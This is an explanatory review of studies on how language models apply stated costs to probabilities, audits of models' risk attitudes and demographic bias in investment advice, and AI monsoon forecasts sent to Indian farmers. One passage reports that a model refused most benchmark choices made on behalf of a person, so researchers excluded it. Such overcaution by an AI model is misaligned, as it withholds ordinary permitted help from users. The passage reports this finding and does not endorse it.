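Suppose the host's assistant starts by treating both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which gives a threshold of 50%. The host's mistakes cost $1,700 and $300, a ratio of 5.7. If stating these costs moves the assistant halfway, it will act as if the ratio were 2.4 and use a threshold of about 30%, the same as the neighbour's. Yamin and colleagues count a result as on target if it is between 80% and 120% of the way, which for the host would mean a threshold between about 11% and 20%.

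The inferred costs usually moved in the right direction, but how far they moved varied widely:

- GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land on target, but its costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings.
- GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to fall short, and its costs moved the wrong way in 25% of settings.
- Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to go too far.
- DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way.

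Adjusting the threshold too little is a fairly mild failure, because the user still gets better advice than before. With evenly spread forecasts, the host would lose $22.50 per forecast with a threshold of 30%, compared with $122.50 at 50%. Moving the threshold the wrong way is much worse, because a host who explained that a storm would be ruinous would get an assistant that was slower to recommend a tent.

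Mistakes of this kind were more common for the balance between missed illnesses and false alarms than for the cost of deferring. For a tent, there is usually no option to defer, so that balance sets the threshold.

Yamin and colleagues also predicted how much each model's decisions would improve if it adopted the stated costs perfectly and kept its beliefs unchanged. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was 0.56, and it rose to 0.91 when they used the costs inferred after the change. From this, they conclude that most of the shortfall came from models adopting the costs imperfectly. That is probably right, but the second correlation was bound to be high because the inferred costs were fitted to the same decisions whose results were being predicted.

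### Giving a model the probability

In another version of the test, the instructions gave the probability that the patient had the condition but no costs. The models' inferred costs changed when they had this better probability, whereas a model with fixed costs would only have made better decisions. The models deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly relative to a mistake. Predictions that assumed fixed costs had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements, compared with 0.75 for predictions that allowed the costs to change.

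Part of this effect may come from the example answer at the end of each prompt, which showed the model how to format its response. In the original version, the example answer was that the model could not decide, which counts as deferring, while in the versions with a probability it was that the model could decide. Models often copy examples, so this difference could have made them more decisive even if the probability had no effect. Rerunning the test with the same example in every prompt would show how much of the effect remains.

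Giving the models the probability also made their decisions more consistent, and the example alone is less likely to explain this. When GPT-5 with high reasoning was given its own earlier estimate, a single set of costs for each condition explained all of its decisions, up from 75%. The share rose from 73% to 95% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 61% to 85% for Llama 4 Scout. But the costs that explained a model's decisions may differ from the user's, so a model can apply a threshold perfectly consistently and still use the wrong one for that user.

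### Why the two studies differ

Some of the difference comes from the models tested. Yamin and colleagues tested only models that have since been superseded, including GPT-5, while Sun and colleagues tested some of the newer ones. Smolin and Wilder (2026) found a similar trend in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave a range of models decisions about kidney disease tests, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. Each prompt expressed the same threshold in one of three equivalent ways. For example, a threshold of 33% could appear as a probability, as a missed case being twice as bad as a false alarm, or as a bet at 2:1 odds. The wording affected the most capable models' choices much less than the others'.

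The tasks were also very different. Sun and colleagues gave models two options and told them to choose the one with the lower expected cost. Yamin and colleagues listed the costs and asked, "Given this loss function, can you make a decision" about the patient, without telling the model to minimise the expected cost. A model might treat that as a question about its confidence and answer no, even when deferring had the highest expected cost.

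The models diagnosing patients also had to form a probability from a description and apply the costs in a single step. Yamin and colleagues gave them costs in one version of the test and a probability in another, but never both. Sun and colleagues combined the two, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning then chose correctly at least 99.8% of the time, judged by its own stated probability. The results are therefore compatible. Capable models with reasoning can apply stated costs to a probability they can see, but may not do so reliably when the probability is implicit and the instruction is vague.

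The studies can't show how much of the improvement came from newer models, clearer instructions or a visible probability. An easy way to find out would be to give one current model the same patients under four conditions: vague or clear instructions, each with and without the model's stated probability in view. Adding deferral as a third option could then show whether it causes separate problems.

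### A design for an assistant

The results suggest a simple procedure for advising the host:

1. The assistant estimates the chance of a storm before the costs come up. Suppose it says 20%.
2. It keeps this figure in the conversation while it works out its advice.
3. It calculates the host's threshold, 300/2,000 = 15%, and compares the two figures.
4. A few lines of ordinary code repeat the comparison and check that the advice agrees.

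Yamin and colleagues compared the probabilities that models stated with and without costs in the prompt. Adding costs typically moved Llama 4 Scout's estimates by 22 percentage points, compared with 10 points when the researchers simply asked again. The other models' estimates shifted less, but the probabilities they stated alongside costs reflected less of the information the models seemed to have than those stated without costs. This gives some support for asking for the probability before mentioning costs.

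Keeping the probability visible to the model reduced Qwen3-8B's regret on all three of Sun and colleagues' tasks. It also raised GPT-5.5's agreement with its own probabilities, but only slightly when the model could not reason. Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs change while they reason, so a probability stated too early may no longer match the model's belief. The assistant should finish reasoning about the weather before it states the 20%.

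For the third step, Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the most capable models will act similarly whether the prompt contains the 15% threshold or the costs used to calculate it. Stating the threshold is still useful with weaker models, and it lets the user see and correct the figure.

Belief loss is the regret that would remain if code chose the action from the model's stated probabilities. Sun and colleagues' figures therefore show how well code would choose, although they did not build a system that checks advice with code. With five features, code would have reduced average regret in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and reasoning level, made no difference in one and increased it in two. For GPT-5.5 without reasoning, regret would have fallen from 0.034 to 0.015. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of using code, because Sun and colleagues averaged five stated probabilities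 for each case before working out the implied action.

One of the two exceptions was Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning. Its choices were better than the ones its stated probabilities implied, so code that silently overruled them would have raised its regret from 0.016 to 0.026. When the advice and the arithmetic disagree, it would be better for the assistant to recheck its probability. For example, its advice may reflect a storm warning that it left out of its 20% estimate, in which case it should correct the probability and run the calculation again. None of these studies tested this kind of review.

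None of them tested the whole procedure with people who supplied their own costs, either. The models received complete and exact figures, but a real host may forget the sound equipment or guess at the damage. The code would then confirm the wrong advice. The check also has to use the person's own threshold, which may not be C/L. If a cautious host wants a tent whenever the chance of a storm is at least 10%, code that compares average expenses would wrongly reject a tent at 12%.

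## Audits: the risk attitudes models bring to their advice

Many people ask an assistant for advice without saying what a precaution costs them or how much risk they can accept. The answer then depends on the assistant's default risk attitude, meaning how cautious or bold it is when it hasn't been told what the user wants. Researchers have studied these defaults by having models make risky choices themselves and by auditing the advice they give clients. Most of the audits concern investments.

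### Six models and 100 people

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people the same three tasks: flying a drone through hidden winds, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and dividing money between safer and riskier assets. In each task, the model or person rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to bold. Comparing decisions made at the same danger rating helps distinguish a model that is cautious because it rates the danger higher from one that is cautious because it accepts less danger.

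Each model completed 100 trials per task. Five of the models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max) ranked in the same order from most cautious to boldest on all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest at drone piloting but the most cautious at triage and investing. Excluding Grok 4 after seeing the results makes the rankings look more consistent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. If all the rankings were random, the probability that at least one of the six models could be removed to make them match is at most 1 in 2,400.

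The stable order may partly reflect how the models use the danger scale. A rating of 60 is not a probability, and a model that tends to give high ratings would seem to accept more danger in every task. The order also doesn't show how cautious a model is in absolute terms. The models' decision thresholds varied between tasks, so the most cautious of the six could still be too bold for a particular user.

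People's risk attitudes varied widely, while the models' fell in a narrow band near the human average. Some of that difference is expected, since a group of 100 will usually contain more extreme members than a group of six. But if people differ this much, even a default set exactly at the human average would be wrong for many users.

Models also differ in how cautiously they play poker. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 chose to play about 45% of hands against copies of itself, compared with roughly 18% to 23% for the three most cautious models. When the researchers raised the compulsory bets from 10 chips to as many as 200, without giving players more chips, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became much more cautious and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. A model may play more hands because it overrates its cards,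 so poker is a weaker test of risk attitude.

### A benchmark of risk behaviour

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured models' certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a model values as much as a gamble. In the basic test, the gamble was a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing, worth 10 on average, and the sure amount varied from 5 to 15 tokens. A model that chooses only by average payoff scores about 9.5, because it starts taking the sure amount at 10. A lower score means more caution.

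GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 9.29 and GPT-5.6 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models increasingly calculate the average and choose the option with the higher one. Older models could usually do the calculation too. Most stated the average in at least 93% of the answers that went against it, but they let details of the situation override it more often.

Following a fixed rule makes a model less sensitive to wording. Dozens of rewordings and irrelevant additions barely affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6, but Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent moved by 0.4 to 1.5 tokens, depending on what the researchers changed. The text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but the paper's figures measure spread, and Opus 5 has the largest.

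Other changes affected more of the models. The researchers varied who would receive the tokens, and in a separate test they offered coin flips worth from $10 to $10 million on average. Each flip paid either 50% or 150% of its average. The last two columns give the approximate discount, which is how far a sure amount could fall below the average before the model chose the flip instead.

| Model | Score for itself | Score for a person | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
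|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 10% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | under 4% | under 4% |

At the highest stakes, Sonnet 5 would take a guaranteed $7.6 million over a coin flip between $5 million and $15 million. Under the formula behind Holt and Laury's price list, that implies a risk aversion r of about 1.9, compared with 1.1 for Opus 5 and Gemini and 0.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. So a test with small sums would underestimate how cautious these models are when the sums are large.

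An assistant's score for a person matters more than its score for itself. Five of the nine models in this test treated recipients differently, and all five were more cautious for a person than for themselves. Kimi K3 had the largest gap, scoring 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a person. Testing only what a model would choose for itself can therefore miss much of the caution in its advice.

Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote 13 realistic scenarios. Most models stayed close to the average in nearly all of them, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six. In one of those six, a pension fund for teachers could earn a guaranteed 5.5% a year or take an even chance of earning 12% or 2%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly cautious here too. Opus 5 acknowledged that the gamble had the higher average but said a shortfall would hurt pensioners who had little chance to recover from it. That is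 a good reason for caution, so a model's distance from the average doesn't measure its error.

A model that looks only at the numbers can miss such reasons. When models chose the higher average, the share of answers that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. It refused to make 69% of the basic choices on behalf of a person. In one scenario about AI autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did.

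Every gamble in the benchmark is a coin flip, which is an important limitation for studying precautions. The host's decision about a tent involves a small chance of a large loss, and people tend to be especially cautious about such risks. A model that ignores risk in coin flips may not ignore it when the chance of disaster is 5%.

### Changing a model's attitude

Simple instructions can change a model's attitude to risk, though not precisely. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave three older models an investment firm's risk questionnaire 100 times each. Their average scores were 20 to 25 by default, 9 to 11 when the prompt described them as risk-averse, and 34 to 39 when it described them as risk-seeking.

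Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared prompting with two other methods on six small open-weight models. On a 13-question risk scale, a cautious prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 25.6 to 14.7, and an aggressive one raised it to 42.2. The same prompts changed the score of a similarly sized DeepSeek model less, from 24.9 to 21.5 and 31.4. Telling an assistant to "be cautious" may therefore affect one model much more than another.

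Next, Wang and colleagues tried to teach the models exact risk attitudes, such as logarithmic utility. They used each target attitude to generate choices between gambles, then tested whether a model would make the same choices on new gambles. Putting sample choices in the prompt did not help, even with as many as 40.

Training worked much better. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the target's choice, matched 58% to 97% of the target's choices, depending on the model and the attitude. Models trained by direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the target's choice over the alternative, matched 85% to 98% and did better in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and attitude. Even a perfect copy of the target would have matched only 94% to 99.9%, because the target's choices were partly random.

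Wang and colleagues gave some of the trained models a questionnaire about five areas of life. Training on gambles had changed their answers about financial risks much more than their answers about health, recreation, ethics and social life. A model trained on how the host treats money might therefore give poor advice about whether to leave a campsite in high winds.

Wang and colleagues did not test large recent models, which may learn better from examples in a prompt. Training a separate model for each user would also be expensive. Capable models can apply stated costs to a probability they can see, so it is simpler to try giving them the user's threshold first.

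### How advice can go wrong

Three different faults can make an assistant's advice wrong for a user:

- **A bad default.** A host who says nothing about risk gets advice that is too cautious or too bold, such as hiring a tent at a 3% chance of a storm.
- **Too little response.** One host wants to keep average costs low and another says a $2,000 bill would be ruinous, but both get the same advice.
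- **Response to irrelevant cues.** Michael and Sarah have the same costs, savings and attitude to risk, but get different advice.

The easiest fault to prove is that a model responds to irrelevant cues. If two clients differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter, any consistent difference in the advice they get is wrong, even if nobody knows what the right advice would be. Testing whether a model responds enough to relevant details requires knowing how far the advice should move, which depends on the user's own threshold. Judging a model's default risk attitude requires a standard for users who have stated no preference, and a later section discusses which standard is justified.

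An assistant's average recommendation may not show whether its default is wrong or it responds too little to differences between clients. Suppose the right portfolios for two clients are 2 and 6, on a scale where 7 is the riskiest. An assistant that recommends 1 and 5 is too cautious with both clients but responds fully to the difference between them. One that recommends 2 and 4 has the same average, but its advice is right for the cautious client and two steps too cautious for the bold one.

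### Stated tolerance and demographic cues

Agliata and Hasso (2026), in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, used a conjoint experiment, which varies many client details at once to measure how much each one matters. They created 1,000 client profiles. Each profile gave the client's risk tolerance as conservative, moderate or aggressive, and the client's name suggested a gender and an ethnicity. They showed each profile five times to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which chose between portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in stocks.

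The table shows how much worse a statistical model predicts the recommendations when it leaves out each detail. A higher number means that the detail mattered more.

| Detail | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated risk tolerance | 7,144 | 6,831 | 4,987 |
| Years until the money is needed | 5,493 | 4,594 | 4,533 |
| Purpose of the investment | 186 | 172 | 186 |
| Age | 80 | 43 | 287 |
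| Ethnicity | 2.9 | 10.1 | 1.1 |
| Gender | 0.5 | 3.7 | 15.3 |

Stated risk tolerance influenced all three models' advice the most, followed by the number of years until the client would need the money. In Bakshi and colleagues' household tests, advice also changed substantially when the stated tolerance changed. But neither result shows that the advice changed by the right amount, because a word like "moderate" doesn't correspond to an exact share of stocks.

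Agliata and Hasso also estimated how often each model would recommend the riskiest portfolio to a white, single, 45-year-old man with moderate risk tolerance, a $300,000 income and 30 years until retirement. They chose this client because he was close to the boundary between two portfolios, where small influences have the largest effect. Each of the other rows changes one detail.

| Client | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
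|---|---|---|---|
| The man described above | 4% | 37% | 17% |
| A woman's name | 4% | 42% | 23% |
| A Black man's name | 4% | 29% | 18% |
| Aged 62 | 2% | 35% | 5% |
| Married with dependents | 2% | 20% | 10% |

The choice of model affected this client's recommended portfolio more than his name did. The models had different defaults, but the experiment can't show which was best because it had no independent standard for the right portfolio.

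Gender had a statistically significant effect only for Claude, which gave women slightly riskier portfolios, and ethnicity only for Gemini, which gave non-white clients slightly safer ones. The significance tests for individual models overstate the evidence for both effects because they treat each model's 5,000 recommendations as if they came from 5,000 separate clients. The models gave the same answer all five times for 83% to 92% of profiles, so the repeated answers add little information. When Agliata and Hasso ran Gemini once per profile with its randomness setting at zero, the ethnicity effect was no longer significant, although the estimates were in the same direction.

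Age and dependents are harder to classify. The profiles already specified when the client would need the money, but a 62-year-old may have less time to earn back a loss, and a parent may have less money to spare. Auditors have to decide which details are relevant before counting any response to them as a fault. Names may also matter more in ordinary conversations, where users often leave out the financial facts included in these prompts.

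### Models compared with professional advisers

King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine models recommended one of seven portfolios to each of ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the advisers and responded less to differences between clients. Some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of their recommendations, although a model can match that spread and still recommend risky portfolios to the wrong clients.

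*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), an earlier version of the study that covered only ChatGPT and Gemini, reported that the advisers' average recommendation was 3.68 on the seven-step scale and that the AI averages were 0.19 to 1.15 steps lower. When the advisers recommended a portfolio one step riskier, the models typically moved by less than a step. This suggests that the models respond too little to differences between clients, as well as being cautious by default. The advisers had to judge clients' attitudes to risk from descriptions that included their wealth, income, experience and lifestyle. Models may respond less to such descriptions than to the explicit labels that Agliata and Hasso used.

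In the published study, the most cautious model's recommendations would turn £100,000 into about £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 for the advisers' recommendations. But a typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the advisers' figure to about £190,300. The researchers calculated that the safer portfolios would reduce long-term volatility only slightly. If so, clients who could leave their money invested would give up growth for little added stability, but a client who might need the money next year has more reason to avoid a sudden loss.

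The advisers are also an imperfect standard, because their advice varied with their own investments, which are irrelevant to the client. Advisers who held more stocks tended to put more of their real clients' money into stocks, and were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. Baeckström and Matkovskyy found a similar effect in Gemini when the prompt included an adviser's personal details and investments. The effect disappeared when they removed those details.

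### Advice that depends on who wrote the prompt

For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had about 1,000 American adults write prompts describing their finances and requesting advice on spending and investing. They then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's advice from age 22 to 89. For each year, the simulation picked a prompt by someone of similar age, income and employment status, replaced the writer's figures with the simulated person's, and converted the model's advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulated people also faced random job losses and market returns.

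Over 99% of the simulated people came to own stocks, which made up about 65% of their investments on average. A third of the survey respondents owned no stocks, and those who did had about 40% of their investments in them. GPT-5.2's advice was therefore riskier than what most users were doing. Most models in the King's study were more cautious than professional advisers, but that is a different standard from users' own behavior.

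Choukhmane and colleagues also calculated the risk aversion that would best explain the advice. It was 5.2 for GPT-5.2 and 5.1 for Gemini 3 Flash, on the same scale as the r in Holt and Laury's formula. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 were close to zero in Mikaelson and colleagues' basic coin-flip test, so a model's choices between simple gambles may be a poor guide to its investment advice. The comparison is rough because the estimate of 5.2 depends on assumptions about wages, taxes and market returns.

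Using the same number for the tent would be a mistake. An r of 5.2 gives a threshold of about 13% for a host with $30,000, but only 0.6% for a host with $3,000 and no other income, who would therefore hire a tent in almost any weather. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.2 gives such advice.

The advice also varied with who wrote the prompt. The researchers reran the simulation using only prompts from particular groups, keeping job losses and market returns the same each time.

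| Prompts written by | Difference in share of risky investments | Difference in wealth at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | −3.5 points | −4.1% |
| People with low financial literacy, compared with high | −2.4 points | −4.1% |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | −0.2 points | −5.7% |

The last group ended up with less because the model advised them to save less, not because it gave them safer investments.

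To find out why the advice differed between men and women, Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the 83% of prompts that did not mention gender. Prompts written by women led to 0.92 percentage points less in risky investments than prompts written by men with the same label. Using the female label instead of the male one lowered the share by another 0.54 points. About two-thirds of the difference therefore came from what people wrote and one-third from the model's response to the label.

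The effect of the label is a response to gender itself, because the labels were assigned at random. The advice may reflect an assumption that women prefer less risk, which could be wrong for the woman asking. The effect of the wording is harder to judge. Men mentioned stocks more often, and women mentioned debt and savings products more often. The advice should differ if those words reflect different wishes or circumstances, but probably not if they only reflect how familiar people are with investing. The survey also recorded people's risk preferences, so comparing prompts by men and women with the same preferences would help to separate these explanations.

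The researchers wrote a detailed prompt that included all of the simulated person's finances and asked for advice based on economic theory. This prompt improved the advice on saving and spending, but the advice remained cautious, with implied risk aversion falling only from 5.2 to 4.7.

### Separating the faults in one audit

None of these audits compares a model's advice with a threshold that the user has chosen. Each can test some faults better than others.

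| Audit | Standard for the default | Test of response to the user | Test of irrelevant cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikaelson and colleagues | The gamble's average | None | Rewording and order |
| Agliata and Hasso | None | Three levels of stated tolerance | Names |
| Baeckström and Matkovskyy | Professional advisers | Comparison with advisers across ten clients | The adviser's own details |
| Choukhmane and colleagues | Economic theory and users' current behaviour | Prompts from different people | Random gender labels |

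An audit based on the tent example could separate all three. Researchers would give an assistant the host's costs and a calibrated forecast, then vary the forecast to find the probability at which its advice changes from no tent to hiring one. They would repeat this with no stated threshold, several different stated thresholds, and different names.

Suppose the assistant switches at 10% when the user states no threshold, at 7.5% when the user asks for 5%, and at 20% when the user asks for 30%. It is moving only halfway from its default to the threshold the user requested. For the neighbour, whose threshold is 30%, the remaining 10-point error would cost $5 per forecast if forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

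The same test could measure the cost of an irrelevant cue in dollars. A small bias can do much more harm in an assistant whose default is already wrong, because the cost of an error grows with the square of its size. If a woman's name moved the host's threshold from the correct 15% to 14%, the error would cost 10 cents per forecast. But if the assistant was already using 5%, a further drop to 4% would add $2.10 per forecast.

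## Operational evidence: real forecasts, real alerts and their users

The experiments and audits so far mostly used invented clients, companies and patients. When forecasts go to real people, the sender rarely knows each person's costs, and the forecast or the advice based on it may leave out an important danger.

### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

In May and June 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers in 13 states forecasts of when the monsoon was likely to reach their area. It updated the forecasts weekly and gave up to four weeks' notice. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) puts the total cost at roughly $1 million, or about $0.027 per farmer.

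Farmers who sow just after the rains begin usually get a longer growing season and higher yields. But early rain sometimes gives way to a dry spell that kills the seedlings, and the farmer has to buy more seed and sow again. The forecasters therefore predicted the start of lasting rain, which they defined as a five-day wet spell with at least the normal amount of rain for such a spell, followed by 30 days without a ten-day dry spell.

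*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team produced the forecasts. They started with a simple statistical model of what a farmer already knows. In one area, long-run records give only a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after June 26, because they have usually started by then. If the rains haven't started by that date, which a farmer can see, the chance is 42%. Beyond one week ahead, AI weather models alone did not reliably beat this simple model. Blending it with two AI models, from Google and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, gave better forecasts than any of the three separately.

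The 2025 monsoon was a hard test for the forecasts. It reached mainland India on May 24, eight days early, then stopped moving north for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted the pause, and their Brier scores were about 20% better than those of forecasts based on long-run records. One season is limited evidence, but the blend had also done well when Aitken and colleagues tested it on past years.

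The first message came too late in seven of the 28 forecast areas, where the rains had already started by the forecasters' definition. Each area was roughly 200 kilometres across, so a forecast could be well calibrated for the whole area but wrong for a particular village.

### Why the forecasters sent probabilities

The ministry didn't tell farmers when to sow. The right date depends on facts that the forecasters didn't know, and two farmers with the same forecast can have different thresholds. If there is a 30% chance that early rain is a false start, a farmer without irrigation may need to wait, while one whose irrigation would save most of the seedlings may do better to sow. Aitken and colleagues add that a family with a secure income from another job may accept more risk than one that lives entirely off its farm.

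If a forecast is calibrated and farmers understand it, no farmer does worse on average with the probabilities than with a yes/no message based on them, because a farmer can always work out the message from the probability and follow it.

This is an argument against sending everyone the same advice. It doesn't rule out personal advice, because the proof assumes that the forecaster can't tailor messages to each farmer. An assistant that can ask about irrigation and savings may be able to give the probability and suitable advice together.

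A calibrated forecast doesn't always help. Some farmers accept the stated probability without adjusting it for what they can see, so receiving the 9% forecast in late June would lead them to replace a good estimate with a worse one. Aitken and colleagues show that a calibrated forecast leaves none of these farmers worse off on average if it includes the information they expect the forecaster to have used. A farmer benefits only if the forecast also contains new information.

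### A good forecast can lower average income

A forecast can help a cautious farmer while lowering their average income, so such a programme can be useful even if farmers don't earn more. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a farmer deciding whether to insure a crop against drought. The table shows the farmer's income.

| | No drought | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 100 | 0 |
| Insurance | 81 | 16 |

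The farmer's utility is the square root of income, so extra money matters less as income rises. Without a forecast, the chance of drought is 10%. The farmer's average utility is 9 without insurance and 8.5 with it, so the farmer doesn't buy it.

Now suppose an accurate forecast rules out drought in 80% of years and gives a 50% chance of drought in the other 20%. The farmer buys insurance only in the risky years. Average income falls from 90 to 89.7, but average utility rises from 9 to 9.3. This change is as good for the farmer as a rise in guaranteed income from 81 to about 86.5. If a trial measured only income, the forecast would appear to have done harm.

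The example also shows how much risk attitude can change a threshold. This farmer should buy insurance when the chance of drought is above 20%, whereas someone who cares only about average income should buy it only when the chance is above about 54%.

Even if a single-season trial can measure how well off farmers feel, its results depend on that season's weather. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a regional flood and the flood doesn't come. The trial will record what farmers spent on precautions but none of the losses that the precautions could have prevented. Adding more farmers from the region doesn't help, because they all had the same weather. Researchers would need to combine results from many years and regions.

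Aitken and colleagues therefore recommend measuring whether farmers change their decisions. If a farmer understands a good forecast and changes plans because of it, the new plan must be better for that farmer on average. The number who change a decision in one season is, on average, at most the number who benefit from the programme, since others may change theirs in a different year. Luck also affects decisions less than it affects harvests, so a trial can detect an effect on decisions with fewer farmers.

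The test of counting changed decisions depends heavily on the forecasts being calibrated and farmers understanding them, so researchers need to check both separately. The weather app that overstated the risk of storms made the host hire unnecessary tents, and the test would count that as a success. It would also count decisions that farmers changed because they misread a good forecast. Even people who understand a percentage may not use it well. In the road-salt experiments, seeing probabilities made some students too relaxed about risks of around 20%. Counting changed decisions also doesn't show how much each farmer gained.

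### How farmers responded

India's Press Information Bureau reported that 31% to 52% of surveyed farmers had adjusted their sowing or land preparation because of the 2025 forecasts. *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, by PxD, the non-profit that helped design the messages, describes phone surveys in three states. The surveys sampled only farmers in places that had received forecasts. Such surveys can't show how many farmers would have changed their plans anyway after seeing the rains stall, and some may say out of politeness that they used a government forecast.

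A randomised trial in the state of Odisha should provide better evidence. Farmers in 57 randomly chosen blocks (subdivisions of a district) received voice calls as well as texts, while farmers in 61 other blocks received only texts. Researchers surveyed 2,058 farmers. The AEA RCT Registry's *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* lists understanding of probabilities and the use of seed and other inputs among the outcomes. PxD's registry marks the trial as completed but gives no results. Because both groups could receive texts, the trial measures the benefit of adding voice calls and may provide little evidence about the forecasts themselves.

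The best evidence that monsoon forecasts change decisions comes from an earlier trial in the state of Telangana, which used a different forecast. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, the researchers first asked farmers when they expected the monsoon. When the forecast implied a longer season than farmers had expected, they cultivated more land and spent 34% more before the harvest. Farmers adjusted in the opposite direction when it implied a shorter season. Averaging the two responses could have cancelled them out and made a useful forecast appear to have no effect.

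The Innovation Commission reports that forecasts changed farmers' behaviour in five of six randomised trials. In the other trial, farmers received up to a hundred messages a month, including market prices and crop advice, and may not have noticed the forecasts. The commission's review isn't independent, because its secretariat is based at a University of Chicago laboratory that helped run the 2025 programme.

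Few of these trials included farming advice. The commission thinks adding it would probably help, and cites an advice service in Odisha that raised profits by an average of $4.50 to $13 per farmer. This result doesn't show whether advice improves on a probability, or whether personal advice works better than the same advice for everyone. The commission calls for research on how to combine advice with forecasts.

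### The 2026 season

In May 2026, the India Meteorological Department launched its own system, which combines AI with conventional weather models. According to *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026), the system issues probabilistic forecasts every Wednesday, up to four weeks ahead, for 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory. These blocks are much smaller than the areas in the 2025 programme, so the forecasts should be more relevant to each farmer if they are still calibrated at that scale.

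The new system also faced a difficult season. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes a delayed monsoon and erratic June rain, which left small farmers less time to sow, as well as weak local advice and limited irrigation. A farmer without irrigation has fewer options even with a perfect forecast. Evidence on how accurate the block forecasts were in 2026, and what farmers did with them, would usefully add to the results from 2025.

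### Do better forecasts lead to better decisions?

The Indian forecasters chose AI models by how well they predicted the event that farmers cared about. More general accuracy scores can be a poor guide. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared the European Centre's conventional ensemble with an AI model called ArchesWeatherGen, which had similar accuracy scores. The study simulated people who used each system to decide whether to protect against frost or heat, or how much wind power to promise to the grid.

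Their main measure was decision calibration, which means the costs a person expects from a forecast match the actual costs. The difference between the two is the cost gap. The table applies this to the host and the neighbour, using average costs over many days with the same forecast.

| Person | Stated chance | Real chance | Action | Expected cost | Actual cost | Cost gap | Loss from a wrong decision |
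|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 20% | 10% | Hire | $300 | $300 | $0 | $100 |
| Host | 10% | 25% | Go without | $200 | $500 | $300 | $200 |
| Neighbour | 10% | 25% | Go without | $100 | $250 | $150 | $0 |

A small cost gap helps a person budget, but it doesn't guarantee a good decision. The host in the top row pays exactly what they expected, but would have saved $100 on average by going without a tent. The neighbour pays more than expected, even though going without a tent was the right choice. Raeth and Ludwig therefore also compare the actual costs.

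The next table shows the largest differences found when people used the AI model instead of the conventional one. Hardy plants die only in severe cold, while sensitive plants die in mild cold.

| Decision | Days ahead | Cost gap | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect hardy plants from frost | 15 | Up to 19% smaller | Up to 15% lower |
| Protect sensitive plants from frost | 15 | Up to 15% larger | Up to 11% higher |
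| Protect people from extreme heat | 10 | Up to 18% smaller | Up to 9% lower |

The AI model was better for some growers and worse for others, even though all of them were deciding about frost. For wind power, the two systems led to similar costs. Raeth and Ludwig suggest this is because the wind decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds, so overall accuracy is a better guide to it.

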